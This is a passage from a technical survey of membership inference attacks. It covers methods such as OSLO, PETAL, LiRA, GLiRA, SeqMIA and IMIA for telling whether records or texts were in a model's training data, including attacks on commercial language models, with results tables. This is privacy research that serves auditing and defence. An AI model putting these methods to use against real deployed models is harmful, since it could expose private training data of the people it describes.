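Li and Zhang allowed 15,000 queries per record, though their results stabilized after about 2,500. Choquette-Choo and colleagues also needed about 2,500 queries per record, which cost roughly $0.25, to match the attack that uses probabilities. Their noise attack outperformed their other label-only attacks with fewer than 300 queries.

The transfer attack makes all its queries to the target before it tests any records. On CIFAR-10 it takes 46,000 queries to relabel the auxiliary data, so it needs fewer queries in total than a boundary attack of 2,500 queries per record once the attacker tests at least 19 records. *LoMime* (2026) uses a copy mainly to save queries. The attacker extracts the copy from the target's labels once, then tests every record on it. On shopping, location and hospital data, the extraction took as many queries as earlier attacks would need to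 test about 1% of the training records. Attacks on the copy were within one percentage point of the accuracy achieved on the target.

The boundary search can also go wrong because its result depends on the random input it starts from. The same record may look like a member in one run and a non-member in the next. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that the usual version of HopSkipJump failed to find the shortest distance to the boundary for more than half of the records. Searching towards every other class first, then continuing with the closest one, succeeded for almost all of them.

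Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, avoid searching for the shortest distance to a label change. Their method, DHAttack, moves every record in a straight line towards the same plain white image and notes where the label changes. Because this distance isn't the shortest, it means little by itself, so the attacker compares it with the distances for the same record on several substitutes, trained on auxiliary data that the target has relabelled.

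Suppose the line has 30 steps. On the substitutes, the label changes after 12 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2. On the target, it changes after 16 steps, which is two standard deviations above that average. If the distances follow a bell curve, only about 2% of models trained without the record would keep the same label for that many steps, so the attacker classifies the record as a member.

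In some tests, such as those on a MobileNetV2 trained on CIFAR-10, DHAttack found over ten times as many members as earlier label-only attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It used 5 to 30 queries per record, plus 20,000 to relabel the auxiliary data. DHAttack uses the substitutes as a baseline for each record to correct for its difficulty, which the transfer attack does not do. The standard version assumes that the attacker knows the target's architecture and training settings.

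### OSLO: one query per record

An attacker can also use local models to work out in advance which single query would be most revealing. *You Only Query Once* (2024) introduced a label-only attack of this kind, but the attacker couldn't adjust it to produce fewer false positives. Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) designed *OSLO*, another such attack, for low false positive rates.

OSLO relies on the fact that a change that fools one classifier often fools others. The attacker looks for a change just large enough to fool a model that was not trained on the picture. If the target still labels the changed picture correctly, it was probably trained on the original.

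1. Train local models of several architectures on the auxiliary data. Use some as source models and the rest as validation models.
2. Use the source models to compute which small changes to the pixels would most increase the loss on the correct label.
3. Apply these changes, raising the limit for each pixel by one brightness level at a time, up to 80 of the 255 levels.
4. Stop when the validation models' confidence in the correct class falls below a threshold, such as 1%.
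5. Send the altered picture to the target. If the target still returns the correct label, call the original a member.

OSLO sets the amount of change separately for each picture. A boundary attack uses the same threshold for every picture, so it labels many non-members as members because they are easy to classify. In OSLO, the validation models also classify these pictures easily, so the attacker changes them more before sending them to the target model.

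Peng and colleagues trained target models on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, or on a smaller set of street-number photographs (SVHN), and trained the local models on separate pictures. They tested the attacks on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The table shows the highest precision each attack reached against a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 while finding more than 1% of members.

| Attack | Queries to the target | Highest precision |
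|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack | 25,000 in total | 60.9% |
| Random noise | About 700 per record | 61.3% |
| Boundary distance, HopSkipJump | About 6,000 per record | 64.5% |
| Rotated and shifted copies of the picture | About 10 per record | 69.2% |
| Boundary distance, QEBA (another search algorithm) | About 6,000 per record | 71.4% |
| OSLO | 1 per record | 96.2% |

The transfer attack did worst. Even at its best setting, about two in five of the pictures it labelled as members were not in the training set. But it had one auxiliary picture for each member, far fewer than in the experiment where it reached an AUC of 0.94, and the target model was less overfitted than in that experiment.

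On CIFAR-100, OSLO had a true positive rate of 6.7% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.3% for the best earlier attack. In a test of this size, that means OSLO identified 67 members and the earlier attack 3, with one false positive each. At a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rates were 18.9% and 2.7%. Across the three data sets, OSLO found 5 to 67 times as many members as the other attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. These multiples are uncertain because the test was small, but OSLO's advantage was also large at 1%.

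The validation models account for much of the improvement. Without them, Peng and colleagues had to change every CIFAR-10 picture by the same maximum amount. With a limit of 16 brightness levels, the attack found 2.3% of members and wrongly flagged 1.4% of non-members. With validation models and a confidence threshold of 1%, OSLO found 7.8% and wrongly flagged 0.9%. The changes had to continue past the point where the validation models first gave the wrong label, because stopping there wrongly flagged 30.8% of non-members. Sending several altered versions of a picture did not work significantly better than sending one.

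The count of one query leaves out the work of choosing the confidence threshold. To aim for a particular false positive rate, the attacker may first need to query the target with altered versions of known non-members. The attacker must also train 12 local models for CIFAR-10 and 18 for CIFAR-100, although these can be of different types from the target.

OSLO's local models are shadow models, not substitutes, so the comparison doesn't support the idea that a label-only attacker needs a close copy. In the transfer attack, the attacker learns about a record only through the target's labels for other records. An attacker using OSLO instead gets evidence from the target's label for a version of the record itself, and needs the local models only to make that label informative.

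### PETAL: estimating a language model's probabilities

A language model produces text one token at a time, and many services return the text without any probabilities. The generated token is then the equivalent of a label. Attackers who do have probabilities often use perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p over the tokens).

Here p is the probability the model gives each token of the text, based on the tokens before it. Low perplexity suggests that the text was in the training data.

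Changing the input and checking whether the answer changes works poorly on pre-trained large language models. In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tried swapping words, replacing words, and translating the text into another language and back. Against the open model Pythia-6.9B, their attacks had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51. They suggest that the model had seen each text only a few times in training, so members were barely more robust than other texts, and that changing whole words was too crude to detect the difference.

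The PETAL attack estimates the token probabilities that the target model doesn't return. It assumes that if the target generates a token close in meaning to the real one, it probably gave the real one a fairly high probability. The attacker uses an open model, called the surrogate, to learn how closeness in meaning relates to probability.

1. At each position in the suspected text, give the surrogate everything before that point and let it generate one token. Record how similar this token is to the real one, and what probability the surrogate gave to the real one.
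2. Fit a straight line that predicts the log-probability from the similarity.
3. Give the target the same beginnings, and measure how similar its tokens are to the real ones.
4. Use the line to turn these similarities into estimated probabilities, compute the perplexity, and call the text a member if the perplexity is below a threshold.

A separate small network computes a similarity score for the two tokens, which is 1 if they are identical. The target has to start again at each position, because after one wrong token it would otherwise continue with a different text.

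One of the paper's own examples is the sentence "We all love Donald Duck." The attacker sends "We all" and the target returns "like" where the text has "love". Suppose the similarity is 0.6. For one surrogate, Pythia-2.8B, He and colleagues report a slope of 3.68 and an intercept of −0.65. These values make sense only if the similarity is also on a log scale, since otherwise a perfect match would get a probability of about 21. The estimate is then

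ln p = 3.68 × ln 0.6 − 0.65 = −2.53, so p = 0.08.

If the target had returned "love", the similarity would be 1 and the estimate 0.52. With one token estimated at 0.08 and two exact matches, the perplexity is 3.6. The estimates miss part of the target's confidence, because an exact match gets the same estimate whether the target gave the token a probability of 0.4 or 0.99.

He et al. mainly used GPT-2 XL, an older open model, as the surrogate. Using other surrogates changed the AUC by at most 0.06. The attacker downloads the surrogate already trained and never trains it on the target's answers, so it is neither a shadow model nor a substitute.

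#### Results on two benchmarks

WikiMIA consists of Wikipedia texts about events. A text counts as a member if its event happened before the target's training data ended, and as a non-member otherwise. Against four open models with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, PETAL had AUCs from 0.58 to 0.64 and true positive rates from 1.6% to 4.9% at a false positive rate of 1%. An attack using the true perplexity had the same range of AUCs.

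MIMIR draws members and non-members from the training and test portions of the Pile, a large collection of text. The table shows AUCs for the largest and smallest of the four Pythia models tested.

| Part of the Pile | True perplexity, 6.9 billion parameters | PETAL, 6.9 billion | PETAL, 160 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (program code) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| DM Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
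| PubMed Central | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Wikipedia | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| arXiv | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| HackerNews | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Pile CC (web pages) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

PETAL nearly matched the true perplexity everywhere except on arXiv, where He et al. think the surrogate handled mathematical markup poorly. They conclude that hiding the probabilities protects these models very little.

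The scores may not measure membership, however. Larger models memorise more, yet on mathematics PETAL did as well against a model 43 times smaller. This suggests that the members and non-members in that part of the benchmark differ in some other way. He and colleagues acknowledge a known problem of this kind in WikiMIA. Its non-members describe later events than its members do, so an older model may do worse on them whether or not it memorised anything.

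PETAL may add to the confusion, because it fits a new line for every text. A line fitted by ordinary least squares passes through the average of its points. If s is the logged similarity, the average estimated log-probability is therefore

surrogate's average ln p + slope × (target's average s − surrogate's average s).

The first term reflects how well the surrogate predicts the text. It contains no information about the target's training set, but it favours texts that any model predicts easily. Ranking the same texts by the surrogate's perplexity alone would show how much this term contributes, as a shadow model would for the transfer attack. The main comparisons don't include that test.

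PETAL's results are stronger for fine-tuned models, which are trained on fewer texts, each repeated more often. On a model fine-tuned on medical conversations, it had an AUC of 0.87 and a true positive rate of 20.7% at a false positive rate of 1%. On one fine-tuned on history texts, the figures were 0.74 and 8.9%. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes a later attack on fine-tuned models whose label-only version, like PETAL, replaces the likelihood with semantic similarity.

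He and colleagues also attacked two commercial models, with AUCs of 0.67 for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and 0.61 for Gemini-1.5-Flash. Testing a 128-token text on the GPT model cost about $0.003. Neither company had published its training data, so the researchers inferred membership from dates, with March 2024 as the dividing line. An attack that only distinguished older events from newer ones would also have scored well on this test.

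## How are distilled copies used to judge what is normal for a record?

PETAL may wrongly identify a text as training data when any language model would predict it well. Attacks on classifiers have the same problem with records that are easy to classify. The attacker can correct for this by comparing the target model's result on a record with the results of models that never saw it.

### Difficulty calibration

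Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, proposed a simple correction. The attacker trains one or more out-models on auxiliary data and subtracts their average score for the record from the target's score:

calibrated score = s(target, x) − average of s(out-model, x).

The score s can be any measure that tends to be higher for members. The table uses ln p, where p is the probability a model gives to the correct class.

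| Record | Target's p | Out-models' p | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy non-member | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hard member | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.11 | 1.10 |
| Hard non-member | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.20 | 1.10 |

Before calibration, the easy non-member looks more like a member than the hard member does. Calibration reverses this order, but it also raises the hard non-member's score to the hard member's level, because the target happens to do better on that non-member than the out-models do. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) found that this kind of mistake occurs in practice: calibration greatly raises the scores of some non-members that an attacker could have ruled out by their high loss. Calibration also gives easy members low scores. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) therefore trains a classifier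 on both the original and the calibrated score.

Watson and colleagues mostly used a single out-model. Calibration raised the AUC of the loss attack from 0.676 to 0.731 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.542 to 0.648 on a small set of German credit records. On CIFAR-100, where the target was badly overfitted, the AUC fell slightly, from 0.911 to 0.903. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell, from 71.2% to 65.7%.

The benefit of calibration is clearer at low false positive rates. Carlini and colleagues ran the plain loss attack and the calibrated attack against a CIFAR-10 classifier, and each had a balanced accuracy of about 59%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the plain attack found almost no members, while the calibrated attack found 1.3% of them.

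### LiRA in full

A small difference between the target's score for a record and the out-models' average is more unusual when the out-models all give the record nearly the same score than when their scores vary widely. Subtracting the average ignores this variation. LiRA accounts for it, and its adaptive version also measures how models score the record after training on it.

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of data, half of them with the record and half without.
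2. Convert the probability p that each model gives to the correct class into log-odds: φ(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. Fit one bell curve to the in-models' values, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and another to the out-models' values, with μ_out and σ_out.
4. Query the target, convert its probability to log-odds φ_obs, and compute the likelihood ratio:

Λ = N(φ_obs; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ_obs; μ_out, σ_out²).

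Here N is the height of a bell curve at φ_obs. The attacker calls the record a member if Λ exceeds a threshold.

LiRA uses log-odds because probabilities bunch up near 1 and losses near 0, so a bell curve fits neither. Log-odds spread these values out, so a probability of 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a likelihood ratio gives the highest possible true positive rate at any chosen false positive rate. This guarantee applies to the exact ratio for the whole model. LiRA uses only the model's confidence on one record and approximates the distributions with bell curves, so it may fall short of the best possible attack.

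Without in-models, the non-adaptive attacker can only ask whether the target is unusually confident for a model that has not seen the record. The score is

1 − Pr[Z > φ_obs], where Z follows the out-models' bell curve.

Carlini and colleagues added the parts of the attack one at a time and measured the true positive rate on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | Out-models only | In-models and out-models |
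|---|---|---|
| Loss, with the same threshold for every record | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Separate threshold for each record | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Log-odds instead of loss | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| Bell curves | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Queries with flipped and shifted versions of the picture | 7.1% | 8.4% |

Extra queries with flipped and shifted copies of a picture help because the target's owner also trained it on such copies. With fewer than 64 shadow models, the standard deviations estimated for individual records are unreliable, and the attack does better with one standard deviation shared by all in-models and another shared by all out-models.

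The full attack found 27.6% of members on CIFAR-100, but only 1.4% of the sentences used to train a small language model on WikiText-103. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), LiRA is still widely regarded as the best black-box attack at extremely low false positive rates.

#### One record in numbers

Suppose the target gives the correct class a probability of 0.98, which is 3.89 in log-odds. The out-models' log-odds average 1.0, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and the in-models' average 4.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8. At 3.89, the in-models' curve has a height of 0.494 and the out-models' curve has a height of 0.018. The ratio of these heights is the likelihood ratio, about 27, which is fairly strong evidence of membership.

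A non-adaptive attacker knows only that 3.89 is 2.4 standard deviations above the out-models' average. About 0.8% of out-models would have confidence at least that high, so the score is 0.992. To keep the false positive rate to 0.1%, the attacker would need a value about 3.1 standard deviations above average, so it could not label this record a member.

#### What distillation changes

Out-models distilled from the target should better approximate what this particular target would have output for the record without training on it. That could change the verdict in either direction. The table gives invented but plausible values for the same record.

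| Out-models | Mean | Standard deviation | Target's distance above the mean | Share of out-models at least as confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on true labels | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 standard deviations | 0.8% |
| Distilled from a target that is cautious about similar records | 1.5 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.003% |
| Distilled from a target that is confident about similar records | 3.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 8% |

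The target's high confidence in a record stands out more against the distilled models if the target usually has low confidence. If the target is confident about all similar records, the distilled models are too, and its confidence in this one no longer suggests that the record was in the training set.

Distillation can also hide part of the signal, because the record may influence the distilled models through the target's answers.

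### Attack D: a threshold for each record and target

In *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021) used distilled out-models in their Attack D to approximate an ideal test, in which someone who knows all the other training records retrains the target without the record in question. An outside attacker can't run that test, though an auditor might be able to, so the attacker labels auxiliary data with the target's answers, hoping the labels carry roughly the same information as the missing training set.

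1. Draw many data sets from the auxiliary data and label each one with the target's probabilities.
2. Train a distilled model on each, using the target's architecture, training method and number of records.
3. Compute the suspected record's loss on every distilled model.
4. Choose a false positive rate α, and set the threshold so that a share α of these losses falls at or below it.
5. Call the record a member if the target's own loss is no higher than the threshold.

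The attacker can choose a target false positive rate before testing anything. With 999 distilled models and a target of 1%, the threshold is about the tenth-lowest loss. 100 models are too few to measure directly the loss that would occur only once in a thousand times. Ye and colleagues handle very low rates by smoothing between the measured losses, whereas LiRA relies on the shape of the bell curve.

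The researchers compared Attack D with three simpler attacks and with the ideal test, Attack L. The table shows the share of 500 members that each attack found on the shopping data, Purchase-100.

| Attack | The threshold depends on | Members found at about 5% FPR | Members found at about 30% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | The record's class | 6.6% | 57.6% |
| P | The target | 6.6% | 59.2% |
| R | The record, using ordinary out-models | 20.4% | 73.0% |
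| D | The record and the target, using distilled out-models | 18.0% | 78.0% |
| L | The record and all the other training records | 81.6% | 96.8% |

Setting a threshold for each record accounted for most of the improvement. Distillation helped further at the higher false positive rate but not at the lower one. Attack D also had the best AUC, slightly above Attack R's, but this difference is uncertain because the AUC comparison used only three targets for Attack D, to limit computation, and ten for Attack R. Attack R found slightly more members at low false positive rates, which Ye and colleagues attribute to distilled models being imperfect stand-ins for retrained ones.

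The gap between Attack D and the ideal test, Attack L, is much larger. At a false positive rate of about 5%, Attack L, which retrains without the record, found more than four times as many members as Attack D. The auxiliary data were a poor replacement for the real training set, even with the target's answers as labels. The record's influence on the distilled models may also have weakened Attack D, whereas Attack L removes that influence completely.

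### The loss-trajectory attack

Attack D uses only finished distilled models. In *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) also used the unfinished ones. They observed that an easy non-member and a harder member can have the same low loss at the end of training, but the easy record's loss falls earlier. Among records with a final loss below 0.02, members' predictions settled after 35.4 passes over the training data on average, compared with 26.1 for non-members.

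A black-box attacker cannot see earlier versions of the target, so the attack uses the stages of a distillation instead.

1. Divide the auxiliary data into two parts. Use one part to train a shadow model with true labels and to provide known non-members. Keep the other for distillation.
2. Distil the target on the second part, saving a copy of the student after every pass over the data. Do the same with the shadow model. The students learn only from their teachers' probabilities.
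3. For each record used to train or test the shadow model, list its loss on every saved copy of the shadow model's student, then add its loss on the shadow model itself.
4. Train an attack classifier to tell members of the shadow model's training set from non-members by these lists.
5. Make the same list for the suspected record, using the copies distilled from the target and the target's own loss, and give it to the classifier.

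The attack needs one shadow model and two distillations, however many records the attacker wants to test. The attacker distills the shadow model instead of saving its real training history because distillation uses a larger data set and runs at a different pace, so the real history would not match the one distilled from the target model. When Liu and colleagues used the shadow model's real history, the true positive rate fell from 5.3% to 2.8%.

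Those results come from a ResNet-56 trained on 10,000 pictures from CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The attacker distilled it with 220,000 other pictures. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 5.3% of members, compared with 0.6% for difficulty calibration with one out-model, 5.0% for the adaptive LiRA with 256 shadow models, and 2.1% for LiRA with only its 128 out-models. LiRA's success was limited here by making one query per record, since Carlini and colleagues had found that queries with altered pictures raised it by half.

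The comparison also included Attack D, which found only 0.1%, but this was not a fair test. Attack D is supposed to compare the target's own loss with a threshold, yet its result and balanced accuracy are identical to those of a version that leaves out that loss and uses the loss of one distilled model. Niu and colleagues have warned that some published comparisons of membership attacks are quite misleading, and this is probably one of them.

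Liu and colleagues also tested which losses the attack needs:

| Losses given to the attack classifier | Members found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|
| Last distilled copy only | 0.1% |
| Last distilled copy and target | 1.2% |
| All distilled copies | 1.7% |
| All distilled copies and target | 5.3% |

The distilled copies mainly show how soon a student can classify the suspected record after training on the target's outputs for other records. The suspected record is not in the distillation data, whether or not it is a member, so the copies do not replay the target's training on it. Their losses give a detailed measure of the record's difficulty, with perhaps a trace of membership passed on through the target's outputs. That would explain why these losses are much more useful alongside the target's own loss, which shows whether the target does better on the record than its difficulty would suggest.

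The attack also depended on the large distillation set. With 20,000 pictures instead of 220,000, it found 1.8% of members, although the finished student was just as accurate. Galichin and colleagues later ran the attack on a CINIC-10 target model trained on 50,000 pictures, using 70,000 for distillation, and it found no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### SeqMIA

*SeqMIA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two distillations but records the highest probability, the spread of the probabilities and two measures of uncertainty as well as the loss. With 50 distilled copies and the target, each measure gives a sequence of 51 values for every record. The attack classifier is a recurrent neural network that processes the values in order, with an added mechanism that gives more weight to the informative stages.

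The researchers chose this design because a record's loss can fluctuate as well as be high or low. Late in the training of a CIFAR-100 model, the loss on almost every member changed by less than 0.01, while the loss on more than half of the non-members changed by more than that. Members' measures also tended to move together. The researchers saw these patterns in models whose training they could watch, and they expected similar patterns in the distilled copies.

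The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1% against VGG-16 models. The attacker knew the target's architecture and training settings. LiRA and Attack D each used 64 local models.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 | GTSRB (traffic signs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive LiRA | 0.62% | 0.10% | 0.31% | 0.00% |
| Attack D | 0.77% | 1.21% | 3.45% | 0.00% |
| Loss-trajectory attack | 0.40% | 2.36% | 0.77% | 0.21% |
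| SeqMIA, loss only | 6.83% | 25.75% | 16.33% | 0.14% |
| SeqMIA, all measures | 11.99% | 37.03% | 24.70% | 0.75% |

SeqMIA also beat the adaptive LiRA, which found 6.38% of members on CIFAR-10 and 19.91% on CIFAR-100. Even when it used only the loss, SeqMIA did far better than the loss-trajectory attack on the three larger collections, so most of its improvement over that attack came from changing the classifier.

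Li and colleagues conclude that the order of the losses carries information that the earlier loss-trajectory attack ignored, because shuffling the losses did not make that attack worse. If they used the same shuffle for every record, this proves little, because a plain network has separate weights for each position in the list and can learn to compare the tenth loss with the eleventh wherever the shuffle puts them. The recurrent network may simply find such comparisons more easily. The choice of classifier matters a great deal. Against a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100, the recurrent network found 21.67% of members, and a transformer, another type of network for sequences, found 0.65%.

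The targets were also unusually easy to attack. Li and colleagues trained them without randomly altered pictures, and the CIFAR-100 model classified all its training pictures correctly but only 29.6% of new ones. A simple threshold on one measure of uncertainty attacked that model with 95% balanced accuracy. The traffic-sign model classified 92.3% of new pictures correctly and leaked much less. SeqMIA found 0.75% of that model's training-set members, which was still the best result in the table for that target.

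### GLiRA

GLiRA, by Galichin and colleagues, makes a smaller change to LiRA. It is the non-adaptive LiRA with distilled out-models in place of shadow models.

1. Draw a random set of auxiliary records and collect the target's outputs on them.
2. Train a local model to match those outputs, ignoring the true labels. One version of GLiRA uses the KL loss, and the other uses squared error on the logits, which the attacker can recover from probabilities.
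3. Repeat until there are 128 distilled models.
4. Convert each model's probability for the suspected record's correct class into log-odds, and fit a bell curve.
5. Compare the target's log-odds with the curve, using LiRA's one-sided test.

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Galichin and colleagues trained the target on 20,000 pictures from the official training set and each distilled model on 20,000 of the remaining 30,000. They tested 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, sending the target ten altered versions of each picture. For CINIC-10, the target and each distilled model had 50,000 training pictures.

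The table shows true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1% when the target and all local models were ResNet-34 networks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty calibration | 1.64% | 3.73% | 2.88% |
| Non-adaptive LiRA | 2.30% | 9.13% | 3.18% |
| GLiRA, KL loss | 5.29% | 14.49% | 6.83% |
| GLiRA, squared error | 6.14% | 17.62% | 5.02% |

On CIFAR-100, the squared-error version found nearly twice as many members as LiRA. Both attacks used 128 local models with the same design as the target, so the comparison is a fairly direct test of training on the target's answers instead of true labels. The earlier result for Attack D was different: it did slightly worse than its counterpart with ordinary out-models at low false positive rates. The two comparisons used different data, targets and ways of setting the threshold, any of which could explain the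 disagreement.

Neither version of GLiRA was better on every measure. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the squared error version found more members on both CIFAR datasets. At 0.01% on CIFAR-100, the KL version found 5.73% of members, compared with 2.23% for squared error, but that rate allows only one false positive, so these results could easily change in another run. The KL version had the highest AUC of the two on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100 it scored 0.925, compared with 0.854 for squared error and 0.787 for LiRA.

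#### Why GLiRA has no in-models

Galichin and colleagues train only out-models, partly to avoid the computation of training new in-models for every batch of suspected records. They also doubt that distilled in-models would be useful, because distillation trains a model to closely match the target's general behaviour and may not capture the subtle differences between members and non-members.

A more basic problem with adding the record to the distillation data is that the supposed in-model can't help the attacker tell whether the target trained on the record. Suppose the target gives the record's correct class a probability of 0.98. The attacker adds the record to a student's training data, with the target's output as its label. The student learns to return something close to 0.98, whether the target's probability was high because it had trained on the record or because the record is easy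 to classify.

### The missing comparison

All four attacks use distilled models to estimate how the target behaves on records it was not trained on. The classifiers in the loss-trajectory attack and SeqMIA also learn from the shadow model's members, but they learn only what is typical of members in general. None of the attacks estimates how the target would behave on a particular record after training on it.

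The one-sided test can give the same score to two records that the likelihood ratio classifies differently. In the worked example, the target's log-odds were 3.89 and the in-models averaged 4.0, so the likelihood ratio was 27 in favour of membership. Suppose another record has the same log-odds on the target and the same out-models' curve, but training on it makes models almost certain of its class, so its in-models average 7.0 with the same standard deviation of 0.8. A value of 3.89 is then far too low for a member, and the likelihood ratio favours non-membership by about 70 to 1. The one-sided test still gives both records a score of 0.992.

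## What is gained by imitating the model on members as well as non-members?

A non-adaptive attacker has no in-models for the suspected record, so they have to infer from other records how training on it would change the model's answer. Two attacks from overlapping research teams do this. PMIA uses ordinary shadow models, and IMIA uses models that imitate the target.

### PMIA: similar records as proxies

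*Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* describes the Proxy Membership Inference Attack (PMIA). The attacker trains 256 shadow models on random parts of the auxiliary data, as in LiRA, and then tests a record in four steps.

1. Collect the record's log-odds from all the shadow models. None of them trained on it, so these values give the out-models' bell curve.
2. Choose auxiliary records that resemble it, called proxies.
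3. Collect each proxy's log-odds from the shadow models that did train on that proxy. These values replace the missing in-models' curve.
4. Compute LiRA's likelihood ratio from the two curves.

The proxies can be all the auxiliary records, those of the same class, or the ten most similar ones. On MNIST and CIFAR-100, proxies of the same class worked better than all the records. Picking the most similar pictures helped further on CIFAR-100 but not on MNIST, where pictures in a class are already much alike.

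PMIA and the non-adaptive LiRA use the same number of shadow models and the same kind of bell curve, so comparing them shows fairly directly what evidence about members adds. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, PMIA found 3.29% of members on CIFAR-10 and LiRA found 0.78%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 11.5% and 8.56%. When Du and colleagues reran both attacks for their own paper, PMIA found 1.84% and LiRA 0.94% on CIFAR-10, and 5.01% and 2.71% on CIFAR-100. PMIA found more members in all four comparisons, from about a third more to over four times as many.

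### How IMIA trains its models

The Imitative Membership Inference Attack (IMIA) keeps the proxies and replaces the shadow models with a few substitutes. Du and colleagues released it as a preprint in September 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026.

The attack measures a model's confidence with a scaled confidence score,

s = ln p_y − ln p_w,

where p_y is the probability of the record's true class and p_w is the highest probability among the wrong classes. If a model gives the true class 0.90 and the strongest wrong class 0.09, the score is ln 10, or 2.30. It is negative when the model's answer is wrong. The score equals the difference between two logits, so the constant that softmax hides doesn't matter.

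To make a local model imitate the target, the attacker minimises

Σ w_i (ln q_i − ln p_i)²,

where p_i and q_i are the probabilities that the target and the local model give to class i. With c classes, the weight w_i is (1 + √c)/(c + 2√c) for the true class and for the target's strongest wrong class, and 1/(c + 2√c) for each of the others. The weights add up to one. With ten classes, the two favoured classes get 51% of the total weight, where equal weights would give them 20%. With 100 classes they get 18% instead of 2%. These are the two classes that determine the confidence score.

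The published version trains the models as follows.

1. Send the auxiliary records to the target. From each class, choose the 100 records on which the target has the lowest loss. These are the pivots.
2. Start a new model and train it on a random sample of the auxiliary data with the true labels. This warm-up lasts 80 passes over the data for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 50 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Save a copy.
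3. Continue on the same sample with the imitation loss. The result is an imitative out-model.
4. Return to the saved copy and train it for 20 passes on the pivots with their true labels. The result is an imitative in-model.
5. Repeat until there are ten pairs.

Step 4 uses true labels because in-models distilled from the target would only learn to repeat the target's answers. Training a model on the true label shows how training changes its confidence.

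It is less clear how much these models learn from the target. The paper's algorithm trains for 100 passes including the warm-up, so on CIFAR-10 only the last 20 are for imitation. The text can also be read as 100 passes after the warm-up, but the reported run times fit the shorter schedule better.

The published algorithm and the preprint differ on how the in-models are trained. In the published algorithm, they start from the warm-up copy, which has never trained on the target's outputs, so the target influences them only through the choice of pivots. In the preprint, Du and colleagues used no warm-up and trained the in-models starting from the finished out-model, which had learned those outputs. Both versions report the same main results, so at least one description must be wrong or incomplete. If the published description is right, IMIA imitates the target only on non-members, and its in-models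 are closer to shadow models.

### Scoring a record

To test a record, the attacker needs three numbers: the target's score s for it, the average score m_out that the ten out-models give it, and the average score m_in that the ten in-models give to the pivots of its class. The membership score is

(s − m_out)² − (s − m_in)².

It is positive when the target's score is closer to the in-models' average than to the out-models'.

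Suppose the target assigns a picture of a ship probabilities of 0.98 for "ship" and 0.01 for "aeroplane", the most probable wrong class. Then s is ln(0.98/0.01), or 4.58. The table compares this picture with two other ship pictures, using invented values.

| Picture | s | m_out | m_in | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard for models that never saw it | 4.58 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.66 − 2.02 = 4.64 |
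| Easy for models that never saw it | 4.58 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 0.14 − 2.02 = −1.87 |
| Very unusual ship | 1.50 | −1.0 | 6.0 | 6.25 − 20.25 = −14.0 |

The target is equally confident about the first two pictures, but only the first looks like a member, because the out-models find it much harder. Multiplying out the squares shows how the score works:

2 (m_in − m_out) × (s − (m_in + m_out)/2).

The first factor gives more weight to records on which the two averages are far apart. The second measures how far the target's score lies above the midpoint of those averages.

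This score ranks records exactly as LiRA's likelihood ratio does if the bell curves for the in-models and out-models have the same width. LiRA estimates the widths from its many shadow models, but ten models are too few for that. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) identifies the same weakness in LiRA and recommends matching the attack's complexity to the number of local models.

The third picture shows a limit of the proxies. If models trained on this ship scored only 1.5 on it, the target's score would exactly match a member's expected score, and the correct in-model average would give a membership score of 6.25. But the attacker uses the same in-model average, m_in = 6.0, for every picture in the class, and so wrongly concludes that this one is a non-member. Pivots are records that are easy for the target, so they are likely to misrepresent hard members in this way.

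For the same reason, two records of one class with the same s and m_out always get the same score, even if training would affect them very differently. LiRA's one-sided test has the same limitation, and class-level proxies do not remove it.

In the adaptive version of the attack, the attacker puts each suspected record in half of the training samples. The in-models, which are trained with the record, therefore learn from the record itself, and no pivots are needed. With ten models, each record has about five in-models and five out-models.

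### The variance argument

In the preprint, Du and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for preferring models informed by the target. Let z be the confidence score that a local model gives to a record, and let o be the target's answers to the attacker's queries. By the law of total variance,

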